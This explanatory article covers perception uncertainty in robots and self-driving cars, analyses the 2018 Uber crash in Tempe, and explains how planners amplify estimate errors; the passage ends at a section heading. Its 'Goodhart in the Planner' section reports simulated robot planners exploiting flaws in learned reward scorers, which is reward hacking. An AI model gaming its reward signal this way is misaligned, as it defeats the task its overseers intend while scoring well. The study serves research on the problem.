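# Perception errors in goal-seeking robots and vehicles, and whether uncertainty should make them more cautious

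## How robots turn sensor readings into movement, and what the dispute is about

Delivery robots, self-driving cars and some factory robots act on an estimate of what is around them. Software calculates this estimate from sensor readings many times a second, and sometimes gets it wrong by missing a person or mistaking one for a box or a bicycle. Other software then chooses a movement that suits the estimate, usually one that also finishes the task quickly. If the estimate is wrong, the movement can injure somebody. Engineers and safety researchers disagree about what a machine should do when its own calculations indicate that the estimate may be wrong, and especially about how cautious it should become.

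A delivery robot on a sidewalk at dusk might detect a low brown shape against a wall ten metres ahead. It could be a cardboard box or a child crouching to tie a shoe. Robots like this already share sidewalks with people. Starship says its robots weigh about 80 pounds without cargo and travel at about 4 miles per hour. They carry twelve cameras, radar and sensors that measure distance by timing reflected light. Robots from a competitor, Serve Robotics, combine cameras with lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance), GPS and motion sensors, according to *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* by the company's head of safety, Streeter (2026).

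### From sensors to wheels

The classic design splits the work into stages, each passing its result to the next. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five stages: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control.

The cameras record colour and texture and the lidar records a cloud of distance points, but these raw measurements do not yet separate the brown shape from the wall behind it. The perception system consists of the sensors and the software that estimates what objects are nearby, where they are and how they move. Detection separates the shape from the background and outlines it. Classification assigns it to a category, usually by giving each category a probability, here 70% box and 30% child. Tracking links the detection to those in earlier images, which gives the object a history and a velocity. The shape has been still for three seconds, which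 is consistent with either a box or a child tying a shoelace.

The prediction stage forecasts where each object will be over the next few seconds, which depends heavily on the object's category. A box will stay where it is, but a child may stand up and step across the sidewalk, so the child's forecast has to cover every spot within a couple of steps. The planner then chooses a path, and the controller turns that path into braking, steering and motor commands.

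People often describe the planner's choice as the "efficient" one. The word has a narrow meaning here: the path has the lowest score on a cost function, a formula that adds up whatever the designers want to keep small. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, give a widely used form:

$$J = w_L L + w_T T + w_S S + w_R R$$

*L* is the length of the path, *T* the travel time, *S* a penalty for jerky motion and *R* the risk of collision. The designers set the weights *w*, which determine how many seconds of delay a given reduction in risk is worth. For the delivery robot, the straight path close to the wall is shorter and faster, but a detour along the far edge of the sidewalk is less risky if the shape might be a child. Which path has the lower total therefore depends on *R*, and the planner can compute *R* only from what the perception system has passed on.

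Some planners treat collision as a constraint instead of a cost. *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning* (Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner whose cost covers only straying from the route and abrupt changes of speed or direction. At every step, the probability of no collision must be at least a chosen level *p*, and the planner rejects any path that fails this test, however much time it would save. The probability still comes from upstream software.

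### What a single label leaves out

Many designs pass only the most likely class to the prediction software, not the full list of probabilities. Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, in *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (2021), described this as typical and noted that the perception software often has the full list. Shah and colleagues (2026) wrote that most autonomous vehicles operate without capturing the uncertainty in what they perceive.

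For the shape by the wall, 70/30 becomes "box". So would 99/1, and so would 51/49. The planner has no means of telling these cases apart, and the close pass gets the same low risk score in all of them. The runner-up disappears too. A 30% chance of a child calls for different driving from a 30% chance of a trash bag, yet both arrive as "box". Then there is what happens over time. If the score for "box" slips from 51% to 49% as the robot approaches, the evidence has barely changed, but the label flips and the forecast flips with it. (Label changes preceded the fatal crash of a self-driving test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.)

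Ivanovic and colleagues counted such flips in a public dataset of drives that Lyft recorded in Palo Alto, California. The most likely class changed during observation for 2.1% of all tracked road users and objects. Most of the changes were between "unknown" and a named class, but about 14,500 objects went from one named class to another. The software labelled one of these, a pedestrian waiting to cross right beside the vehicle, as a car. Taking a majority vote over half a second of labels corrected only 1–3% of the switches, because the wrong labels tended to last. The reverse mistake, labelling a car as a pedestrian, makes the forecast so uncertain that the vehicle may swerve for no reason.

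Passing the planner the full list of class probabilities would help only if those probabilities were accurate, and in the Lyft data they were not. The top class had a probability above 90% on average, even though the labels were switching. A planner that received "97% box, 3% child" from such a classifier would be little better off than one that received only "box".

### Kinds of error and kinds of uncertainty

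The Lyft probabilities lacked calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency. If a calibrated classifier scores each of a hundred shapes as 70% box and 30% child, about seventy will be boxes and about thirty will be children, but the scores can't show which are which. Engineers usually check calibration under the conditions in which they trained the detector, and according to *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), it often fails when conditions change, sometimes for one class of object and not another.

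A missed detection occurs when a robot fails to register a real hazard, and a false alarm occurs when it registers one that doesn't exist. The child labelled as a box fits neither category neatly. The robot has registered an object, so it will probably not drive straight into it, but it has missed the hazard, which is that the object may move. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, lists false and missed detection among the hazards that arise "without system faults".

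In *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) model measurement error as constant random jitter around the true value. They model missed detection as random switching between periods when the object is detected and periods when it is not, either of which may last a while. A controller can average out jitter, but it has no new readings to average while the object goes undetected.

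There may also be no warning of the gap. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) points out that detectors attach a confidence to each object they report but give no explicit figure for areas where they report nothing. Robots therefore tend to treat those areas as safe. A reading of "30% child" is somewhat easier to handle in that respect, because it at least includes a figure for the uncertainty.

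The doubt can have two sources. One is noise, as when a camera image is so grainy at dusk that a box and a crouching child ten metres away may produce almost the same few pixels. More dusk photographs from the same camera would not separate them. The other is unfamiliarity, as when the child is wearing a cardboard robot costume and the training images contained nothing like it. Adding similar images to the training set would help. Researchers call the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) showed the difference experimentally in image-reading networks. As the training set grew, epistemic uncertainty shrank while aleatoric uncertainty stayed roughly constant. Images unlike the training set raised only epistemic uncertainty.

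Measuring something additional can reduce noise, as *JUCAL* (2026) notes, so "irreducible" is too strong a word for it. A thermal camera, for example, would distinguish a warm child from a cold box. Whether the source of uncertainty matters depends on what the robot can do next. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the source may be irrelevant to a machine forced to decide at once, since a 30% probability counts the same either way. But a decision-maker can often wait, decline or gather information first, and then it is useful to know whether another look would resolve the uncertainty. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) objects that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for many different ideas, so two papers that both report "epistemic uncertainty" may have measured different things.

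### Acting on a doubtful estimate

A robot's movements change what its sensors pick up next. Engineers call this operating in closed loop, and Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write it in one line:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t,\; g(h(x_t, e)))$$

In the formula, the machine is in state $x_t$ (its position, speed and so on) in an environment $e$, which might include rain or fog. Perception $h$ turns these into an estimate, the controller $g$ turns the estimate into a command, and the physics $f$ carries the machine into its next state, where the cycle repeats. Because each command affects what the machine senses next, an error in $h$ can grow or be corrected over later cycles. If the delivery robot slows down, it collects more images of the shape before reaching it, and the 30% may rise or fall. If it steers close along the wall, the shape may slide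 out of the camera's view. Open-loop tests miss these effects because they put the vehicle back on its recorded path at every step, whatever it decides.

A robot can allow for an uncertain estimate by keeping a safety margin, meaning extra distance, extra time or a lower speed. The planner of Shah and colleagues derives a margin from a probability. It draws an ellipse that should contain the other vehicle's centre with probability *p*, enlarges it by the dimensions of the two vehicles, and stays outside the enlarged ellipse. If the position error has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres in every direction, the ellipse for *p* = 95% is, before enlargement, a circle with a radius of about 25 centimetres, and tripling the error triples that radius. The method depends heavily on calibration. If the true errors are twice as large as the stated ones, the circle meant to hold 95% of cases holds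 about 53%. Designers can also set margins from a record of past errors, which is the idea behind conformal prediction.

When the robot determines that it cannot safely continue, it needs a fallback action, such as stopping, pulling over or asking a person for help. An automated driving system is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while engaged. The European Commission calls such a system's fallback a minimal risk manoeuvre. The manoeuvre ends in a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that lowers the risk of a crash. BSI, the British standards body, gives examples in its vocabulary entry *Minimal risk condition*. A car on a highway with a minor sensor fault may move to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged front lidar may halt on the spot. Starship says its sidewalk robots slow down for an object alongside and stop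 for one in front. Serve's robots can flag a situation to a remote supervisor, who guides them out of it.

Small robots are easier to stop. Streeter writes that Serve's robots brake at about half the acceleration of gravity. At 4 miles per hour, that gives a braking distance of about a third of a metre. A car going ten times as fast and braking equally hard needs about 33 metres.

### Robots that use no labels

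Some newer machines have no separate stages. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) dates the turning point to 2024, when version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single neural network that runs from camera input to steering and acceleration. *Training Generalist Navigation Policies via Action Self-Distillation* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to a small rover, using one model that takes the front-camera image, the rover's recent positions and an instruction, and outputs a path. The rover succeeded in 95% of outdoor trials, with tasks such as following a sidewalk or going to a statue.

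A network of this kind may never express the judgement "70% box, 30% child" in a way an engineer could read. Some end-to-end driving systems skip object detection altogether, and others learn it as a side task, as *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes. The rover's model writes a short description of the scene before the path, with an entry for moving agents, so the word "child" could appear there, but no separate planner receives a probability for it. This design avoids the loss of information between stages, which goes beyond the runner-up class. Kapse notes that a detector typically passes on only an outline and a label, and drops the surroundings, such as a parent standing two steps away. But bad decisions are hard to trace to their causes, and there is no obvious place to insert a rule such as "slow down if the chance of a child exceeds 5%". Designers can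 still put rules around the network, as Serve does with a layer of fixed limits on top of its learned software.

### The question and the four views

A robot could avoid collisions by staying parked, but it would never reach its goal. Miao and colleagues explicitly rule out this solution. The dispute is about whether uncertainty about what is in front of a robot should make it more cautious, and if so when, by how much and in what way.

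One view is that a robot should widen its safety margins as its perception becomes less certain, by enough to cover its likely errors. Another is that it should consider every possibility, weigh each by its probability and the harm a mistake would do, and take the action with the lowest expected harm. A third is that caution should have a limit, because sudden braking, blocked paths and stranded vehicles also hurt people. Some safety engineers would rather protect people by means that work whether or not the robot recognises them, such as low weight, low speed, fences and sensors that stop the machine for any object.

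## How changing labels led to the fatal Tempe crash in 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, an experimental self-driving car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had built the car by adding its own sensors and automated driving system to a Volvo XC90 SUV. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the system failed. The sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away. The road was dry, the street lights were on, and nothing blocked the view, but the software did not plan to brake for her until 0.2 seconds before impact.

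The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Its investigators worked largely from the car's recordings, which Uber supplied. The automated driving system was still in development and ran only on test routes that Uber had mapped in advance. By the end of 2018, Uber had changed most of the design choices that contributed to the crash.

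### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was driving north in the right-hand lane, just under the 45 mph limit. Herzberg was crossing from the median on the car's left, away from any crosswalk. To reach the car's lane, she had to cross two turn lanes that were just forming and then the left through lane. The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other" (unknown), but it never labelled her a pedestrian.

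| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Speed (mph) | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None | 44.3 | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Static, outside the car's path | 44.6 | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static, outside the car's path | 44.8 | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Driving along the left through lane | 44.8 | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other | Switches between static and driving along the left lane | 44.7 | Plans to slow for a right turn ahead |
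| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static, outside the car's path | 44.6 | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Riding along the left through lane | 44.6 | None |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | 43.8 | Plans to steer around the object, to its right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | 43.2 | Steering plan no longer works; action suppression begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | 40.5 | Suppression ends; alert sounds; plans a gradual slowdown |
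| 0.02 | No change | No change | 39.0 | Operator takes the steering wheel |
| 0 | | | 39 | Impact |

In the last two seconds before the impact, the car was slowing for a right turn on its planned route. It may not have started its gradual slowdown for Herzberg before the operator took the wheel. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

### How the software treated each new label

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal assigned according to its label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was normally to continue along the lane. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions and treated it as new. It couldn't calculate a velocity from a single position, so it usually predicted that the object would stay where it was.

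The software changed Herzberg's label repeatedly, and each time it treated her as a stationary object in another lane. When a label lasted long enough for the software to work out some movement, it used her assumed goal to predict that she would travel up the left lane with the traffic, which also would have kept her out of the car's path.

The pedestrian's positions alone would have been enough to predict the collision. The NTSB places her about 10 feet from the median kerb 5.6 seconds before impact. At 3.9 seconds before impact, she was entering the left through lane, which began about 20 feet from the kerb, judging by the published lane widths. Her speed was therefore roughly 1.8 metres per second, a brisk walk. Extending a straight line through these two positions, without using any label, predicts that she would enter the car's lane about 1.5 seconds before impact and be in front of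 the car when it arrived. This is a rough reconstruction, and live measurements would have been noisier, but the car was still 74 metres away when she reached the second position.

According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical report from the same investigation, the software also assigned no goal to objects labeled "other" and did not count them as possible obstacles unless they were directly in the car's path. That default is sensible for a traffic cone, but "other" meant only that the software had failed to identify the object, which could still move.

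Driscoll (2019), in *NTSB report on Über fatal accident in Tempe*, a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, questioned the whole preoccupation with labels. On this view a car needs just two classes: things it must not hit, and things it can safely hit, such as snow or plastic bags. With that rule "other" would have been as good a reason to brake as "pedestrian". It would have helped only late, though, because Herzberg did not reach the car's lane until about 1.5 seconds before the impact. To brake earlier, the software also needed to know which way she was moving. (Some newer designs add a separate lidar channel that can brake for anything occupying the space ahead before it has a reliable velocity, as Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026), in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, describe.)

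Uber's system also assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing the road only when they were near a crosswalk. According to the analysis in the NTSB report, the system could still identify pedestrians anywhere, and if it labelled someone a pedestrian continuously, it might predict a crossing from the person's observed velocity. The missing goal therefore mattered less in this crash than the lack of a pedestrian label. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reported that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, and one sentence in the NTSB report can be read that way. Omitting the goal was still strange, because Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing between intersections, operators said they routinely met them, and the test fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times.

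The last of these choices wasted time when very little was left. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software detected an unknown object partly in the car's lane, assumed it was static, and planned to pass it on the right. Herzberg was walking to the right, so the plan steered the car toward the space she was about to enter. The plan remained valid for 0.3 seconds, until her next recorded position ruled it out.

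### Action suppression and the braking limits

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software calculated that a collision was imminent. The situation met Uber's definition of an emergency, which was that avoiding a collision would take a deceleration above 7 m/s² (0.71 g) or a jerk above 5 m/s³. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, so a limit on it controls how abruptly the brakes come on.

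In an emergency, the software held back its planned braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, while the operator had a chance to take over. Uber told investigators that it wanted to stop false alarms from causing extreme manoeuvres. The worry was reasonable for an unfinished system, since a car that brakes hard for no reason may be hit from behind. Of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode, 25 were rear-end collisions.

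According to the final report, the system alerted the operator only when the one-second delay ended, 0.2 seconds before the impact. IEEE Spectrum, however, reported that the alert came when the delay began.

The system then calculated whether braking within the two limits could still prevent the collision. If so, the car would brake as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it would sound the alert and slow down gradually. Uber had not designed the system to brake at the maximum just to make a collision less severe.

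These rules worked badly together. By definition, an emergency already needed harder or more abrupt braking than the limits allowed, and after another second at this speed the car was about 19 metres closer. Unless the hazard had moved away or the software had found a way around it, the car still couldn't prevent the collision within those limits and would only slow gradually, so the most dangerous cases got the weakest braking. The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing braking might be technically reasonable, but criticised combining this with the rule against braking to reduce the severity of a crash.

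### How much earlier braking would have helped

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what braking would have done. It is not the NTSB's own. Suppose that the deceleration starts at zero, rises at a constant jerk *j*, and levels off at 7 m/s². While it is rising, a car with initial speed $v_0$ has the following speed and distance travelled after *t* seconds:

$$v(t) = v_0 - \tfrac{1}{2}jt^2, \qquad d(t) = v_0t - \tfrac{1}{6}jt^3$$

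From then on, it slows at a constant 7 m/s². Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 metres from the impact point 2.6 seconds before the crash and about 22 metres away 1.2 seconds before.

| Braking begins | Jerk limit 5 m/s³ | Jerk limit 20 m/s³ |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6 s before impact | Stops about 8 m short | Stops about 18 m short |
| 1.2 s before impact | Hits at about 35 mph | Hits at about 23 mph |

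The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Braking from 2.6 seconds before impact, when the label first changed to "bicycle", would have prevented the crash under either jerk limit. Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact would not have prevented it within Uber's limits, but at the higher jerk limit the car would have hit her with about a third of the energy.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the jerk limit made more difference than the deceleration limit. At 5 m/s³, the brakes take 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², so the car would have hit her before it was braking at its permitted maximum. At 20 m/s³, they take 0.35 seconds. *OnCue* (2026), a paper on generating dangerous driving scenarios for tests, derives a jerk of 13.9 m/s³ from a performance model in a UN regulation on automated driving. Uber's original limit of 5 m/s³ was a little over a third of that.

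The car could brake harder than its software allowed. Tempe police measured an average deceleration of 0.92 g on that stretch of road. If the car had braked that hard immediately at 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have needed about 21 of the remaining 22 metres to stop. A stop was therefore barely possible, and any delay in the brakes would have prevented it.

All of these figures are based on the simplifying assumptions that the brakes responded immediately, that the car was not already slowing slightly for the turn, and that Herzberg stayed at the impact point. In fact she was walking, and a slower car would have given her more time to get clear. The estimate for 2.6 seconds also depends on a larger assumption, that the software had some reason to brake at that moment, although its own predictions gave it none.

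### The operator and the disabled Volvo brakes

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road and the driving system while distracted by a personal phone. The phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, the operator spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where the phone was. The last glance began about 6 seconds before the impact and lasted about 5 seconds. According to the investigators, an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

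The NTSB found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing safety risks poorly, overseeing its operators ineffectively, and lacking measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that seldom fails. It traced all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed as contributing causes that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and that Arizona's transportation department did not oversee testing sufficiently.

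The case for blaming the operator overlaps with the case for blaming the software, because Uber knew that its perception and planning software would make mistakes and relied mainly on a person to notice them in time. In late 2017, it cut the number of people in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but Uber rarely reviewed the recordings. When it did, between April 2017 and February 2018, it found 18 operators breaking its phone rules.

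Volvo had fitted the XC90 with another safeguard, a system that warns the driver of a likely collision and then brakes automatically, including for pedestrians and cyclists. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's own software was driving. Volvo and Uber gave two reasons for this. Their radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and the brake module had no way to choose between conflicting commands.

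Volvo later simulated the crash with its system active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The system issued a warning 2.5 seconds before the original impact and braked 1.4 seconds before it. It avoided her in 17 variations, because the slower car gave her time to walk past, and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and its simulation assumed ideal sensors. The car was also travelling at the top of the pedestrian system's speed range, which extended to 43 mph. However, Thatcham Research, a British organisation, repeated the situation on a closed course with the same model, the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed a great deal before hitting it.

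### What Uber changed afterwards

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and started again in December 2018. Several of the changes it had made by then reversed the choices described above:

- The software kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed, and used them to predict its path.
- It could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road away from a crosswalk.
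- Uber phased out action suppression.
- The car would brake in an emergency even if this could only reduce the severity of a collision, and the jerk limit rose from 5 to 20 m/s³.
- Volvo's warning and braking system stayed on while Uber's software was driving. Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command took priority.

Uber also put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that chimes when the driver looks away for several seconds. It restricted testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Uber told the NTSB that, under those conditions, removing action suppression had not led to more hard braking for false alarms. That is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how often a car would brake for false alarms at 45 mph, when it has to react to objects much farther away, using weaker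 sensor data.

The company then ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. The new version labelled Herzberg a pedestrian from about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross in front of the car. It began braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact, and the simulated car did not hit her.

This result came from Uber's own test on a case its engineers already knew well, and the new software differed from the old in many ways. The new version also got the label right early on, so the simulation did not show whether the retained tracking history would have saved her if the label had kept changing.

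### The label changes as a warning

The changing labels were a sign that the software could not identify what it was tracking. Within 2.6 seconds, the lidar labels alternated several times between "other" and "vehicle", then changed to "bicycle". A real vehicle or bicycle might produce one such change, but repeated changes suggest that none of the labels fits. Uber's software could have detected this without using probabilities, by comparing each label with the earlier ones. Instead, after every change, it treated the latest label as certain and the object as newly detected.

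In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) cite the Tempe crash and propose a rule that a computer can check. A newly detected object must receive a class within one second and keep it until the object disappears. If this is too strict, they suggest requiring the right class in only a share of camera frames, such as four out of every five. They designed the method to check recorded data, not to run in a moving car. Still, by the timeline above, the perception system had broken the strict rule at least 3.8 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 70 metres away.

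The system could have warned the operator at that point, 3.8 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that a human driver could have stopped the car by braking fully about 2 seconds before impact, so the warning would have left the operator nearly 2 seconds to look up and brake. The actual alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

The planner could also have treated the changing labels as a reason to slow down. In *Fast or Accurate?*, Cooper and Levy (2022) argue that the car had no adequate way of handling its uncertainty and that slowing down to resolve it would probably have been safe, since there was no other traffic. They describe the fault less precisely than the investigators did, writing that the sensors disagreed about whether a pedestrian was there and agreed only after the car had hit her. In the recorded data, nearly all the changing labels came from the lidar, and none of them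 was "pedestrian". Their suggestion to slow down is better supported. Gentle braking at 2 m/s², starting 3.8 seconds before impact and well within Uber's limits, would have brought the car to the impact point nearly a second later, at about 25 mph. Herzberg would have been more than a metre farther across and might have been clear of the car. The extra time would also have given the software several more readings of her position.

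A rule of this kind would also have slowed the car for harmless objects. Labels change in ordinary driving too, as in the Lyft recordings, and a car on a busy street tracks many objects, most of which are parked, moving away, or far from the road ahead. Limiting the rule to objects getting closer to the car's path would have removed many of the false alarms, but to apply that limit, the software would have needed to keep each object's tracking history.

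## Why a planner that seeks efficiency can make perception errors worse

Just before the Tempe crash, Uber's software planned to steer into the space that Elaine Herzberg was about to enter, because it had misclassified her as a stationary object. A planner that searches for the most efficient path may make this kind of mistake systematically, by favouring paths whose risk the perception system has underestimated. A modest perception error can then do more harm than it would if the robot chose its path some other way.

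There are three reasons to expect that seeking efficiency can make perception errors worse. The planner's search favors paths whose risks it has underestimated, efficient paths leave little room for error, and the robot's choices can take it to viewpoints from which nobody has tested its perception. The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others.

### Choosing the path that looks cheapest

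Suppose the delivery robot's planner generates ten paths past the brown shape by the wall and estimates the cost of each, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The path with the lowest estimate may really have a low cost, or its estimate may just be too low. On average, the chosen path's true cost is higher than its estimate, even if the estimates as a whole have no bias. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They described business decisions in which a manager picks the option with the highest estimated value and is later disappointed. The planner picks the lowest cost instead, so the signs are reversed.

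The simplest case has *n* paths with the same true cost *c*, and independent, normally distributed errors with standard deviation σ:

$$\hat c_i = c + \sigma z_i, \qquad z_i \sim N(0,1)$$

The planner takes the path with the smallest $z_i$. Because the normal distribution is symmetric, the smallest of *n* draws lies as far below zero, on average, as the largest lies above it. All *n* draws fall below a value *z* with probability $\Phi(z)^n$, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and φ its density. Differentiating this gives the density of the largest draw, whose mean is

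$$m_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \, n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

The chosen path therefore has an average estimated cost of $c - m_n\sigma$, while its true cost is still *c*. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces Smith and Winkler's values for $m_n$: 0.56 for two options, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026) gives an average distance of 5.015 between the largest and smallest of 100 draws, and $m_{100}$ is half of that, about 2.51. If every path really costs 100 and σ is 10, the lowest estimate averages about 85 among ten paths and about 75 among a hundred.

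Choosing the path with the lowest estimated cost does no harm when all the paths have the same true cost, but it can cause mistakes when the planner compares that path with another option, such as stopping. Suppose stopping has a cost of exactly 80, the planner's estimate of that cost is accurate, and stopping is the right choice. A planner with a single candidate path would drive on only if its estimate for that path was more than 20 too low, which happens about 2% of the time. With ten candidates it would drive on 21% of the time, and with a hundred, 90%, even though the perception system is no less accurate. A limit on estimated collision risk can fail in the same way, because with enough candidates, the planner will underestimate the risk of one that should have been rejected and accept it.

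The true costs need not be equal. Let $i^*$ be the path with the lowest estimate and $i'$ the path with the lowest true cost. Then

$$c_{i^*} - \hat c_{i^*} \;\ge\; c_{i'} - \hat c_{i^*} \;\ge\; c_{i'} - \hat c_{i'}$$

The first step holds because no path has a lower true cost than $i'$, and the second because no path has a lower estimated cost than $i^*$. If the estimates are unbiased, the right-hand side averages zero, so the left-hand side, the amount by which the chosen path's true cost exceeds its estimate, must average zero or more.

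Equal costs are the worst case, though. Smith and Winkler also worked through three options whose true values were a fixed step apart, and later corrected a simulation error that had made their figures too low (*Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"*, 2007). In the corrected figures, the average disappointment falls from 0.85σ with no step to 0.54σ with a step of one σ, 0.21σ with two and 0.07σ with three. With a step of three σ, the decision-maker picks the best option 98% of the time.

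Shared errors also weaken the effect. If a hundred paths all pass the same misjudged object, the error they share doesn't favour any one of them. With a correlation of 0.9 between every pair of errors, the shortfall for a hundred paths shrinks from 2.51σ to about 0.79σ.

The errors that matter most for the delivery robot are the ones that differ between routes, because choosing the best-scoring route steers it toward hazards it has missed and away from false alarms. If the software mistakes a child for a box, the path close to the wall scores better than it should, while the score for the far edge of the sidewalk hardly changes, so the robot takes the path by the wall. If the software mistakes a box for a child, the robot keeps away from the wall and loses a second or so.

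Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what one would have expected beforehand. If the true costs of such paths are normally distributed around an average μ with standard deviation τ, the adjusted estimate is

$$\mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(\hat c_i - \mu)$$

When all the estimates are equally reliable, moving them toward the average doesn't change the order of the paths, but it does keep the top-ranked path from looking better than stopping when it isn't. Less reliable estimates move further toward the average, so a path that looks efficient on poor evidence can no longer rank first. Ben-Haim points out the practical difficulty of obtaining these distributions.

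### A planner that exploited learned scores

The most direct measurement of this effect in robot planning concerns learned rewards, not object recognition. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) trained small neural networks to score how well a simulated robot was doing a task, using pairs of recordings that a person or a simulated labeller had compared. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once somebody optimises for it. The result applies to perception only by analogy, in that a planner also searches through cost estimates that come from cameras and lidar.

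The planner started from a policy that imitated demonstrations. At each step it made 256 noisy variations of that policy's plan, scored them, and carried out the first action of their weighted average. "Harder" search put more weight on the highest-scoring plans. Because everything ran in a simulator, Bakshi and Bose could also calculate the true reward.

On a drawer-opening task, the imitating policy succeeded in 10 out of 10 runs without search. With a scorer trained on 300 comparisons by one of the researchers, hard search succeeded in 0 out of 20, and the true return fell by 76%, from 898 to 216. The same search using the true reward raised the return to 1,090, so the harm came from errors in the scores. In recorded runs, the arm either parked in a corner that the scorer rated highly but the training data had never covered, or pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle.

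A scorer could do well on the usual accuracy test and still rank the planner's proposals badly. One scorer agreed with 88% of the held-out comparisons, but its scores for the planner's own 256 proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns. For a simulated hopping robot, by contrast, the scorer's correlation was 0.08 on the labelled data and 0.66 on the proposals. The scorer trained on human comparisons had the best test accuracy, 97%, but did worst. Further tests suggested that the cause was 55 pairs the person had been unable to tell apart, because the planner needed to rank close cases like these. A detector's average accuracy on a test set might be just as poor a guide to its accuracy on the few paths a planner is choosing among.

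In a separate test, the robot carried out the best-scored of *N* noisy actions. On the drawer task, with a scorer trained on 500 comparisons, choosing among 16 actions gave a lower return than taking one noisy action unscored (530 against 755). With 2,000 comparisons, choosing helped at every *N*. On a window-opening task, choosing helped throughout, even with few comparisons. The tasks were all simulated and most results average only ten runs, so the effect sizes are rough, but the drop from ten successes to none is unlikely to be due to chance.

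Bakshi and Bose also derived how hard a planner should search. In the worst case, the scorer's errors can cancel a gain as large as their spread across the proposals multiplied by how far the planner shifts its weights. If the errors vary more than the scores, no search can guarantee an improvement. The practical version of their method sets the strength of the search by checking the scorer on 100 ranked pairs of the planner's own proposals. When the simulator ranked the pairs by true return, the drawer opened in all 50 runs. It opened in only 5 of 10 runs when the researcher whose labels had trained the scorer ranked the pairs instead, because the scorer and the researcher made the same mistakes.

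### Less room for error

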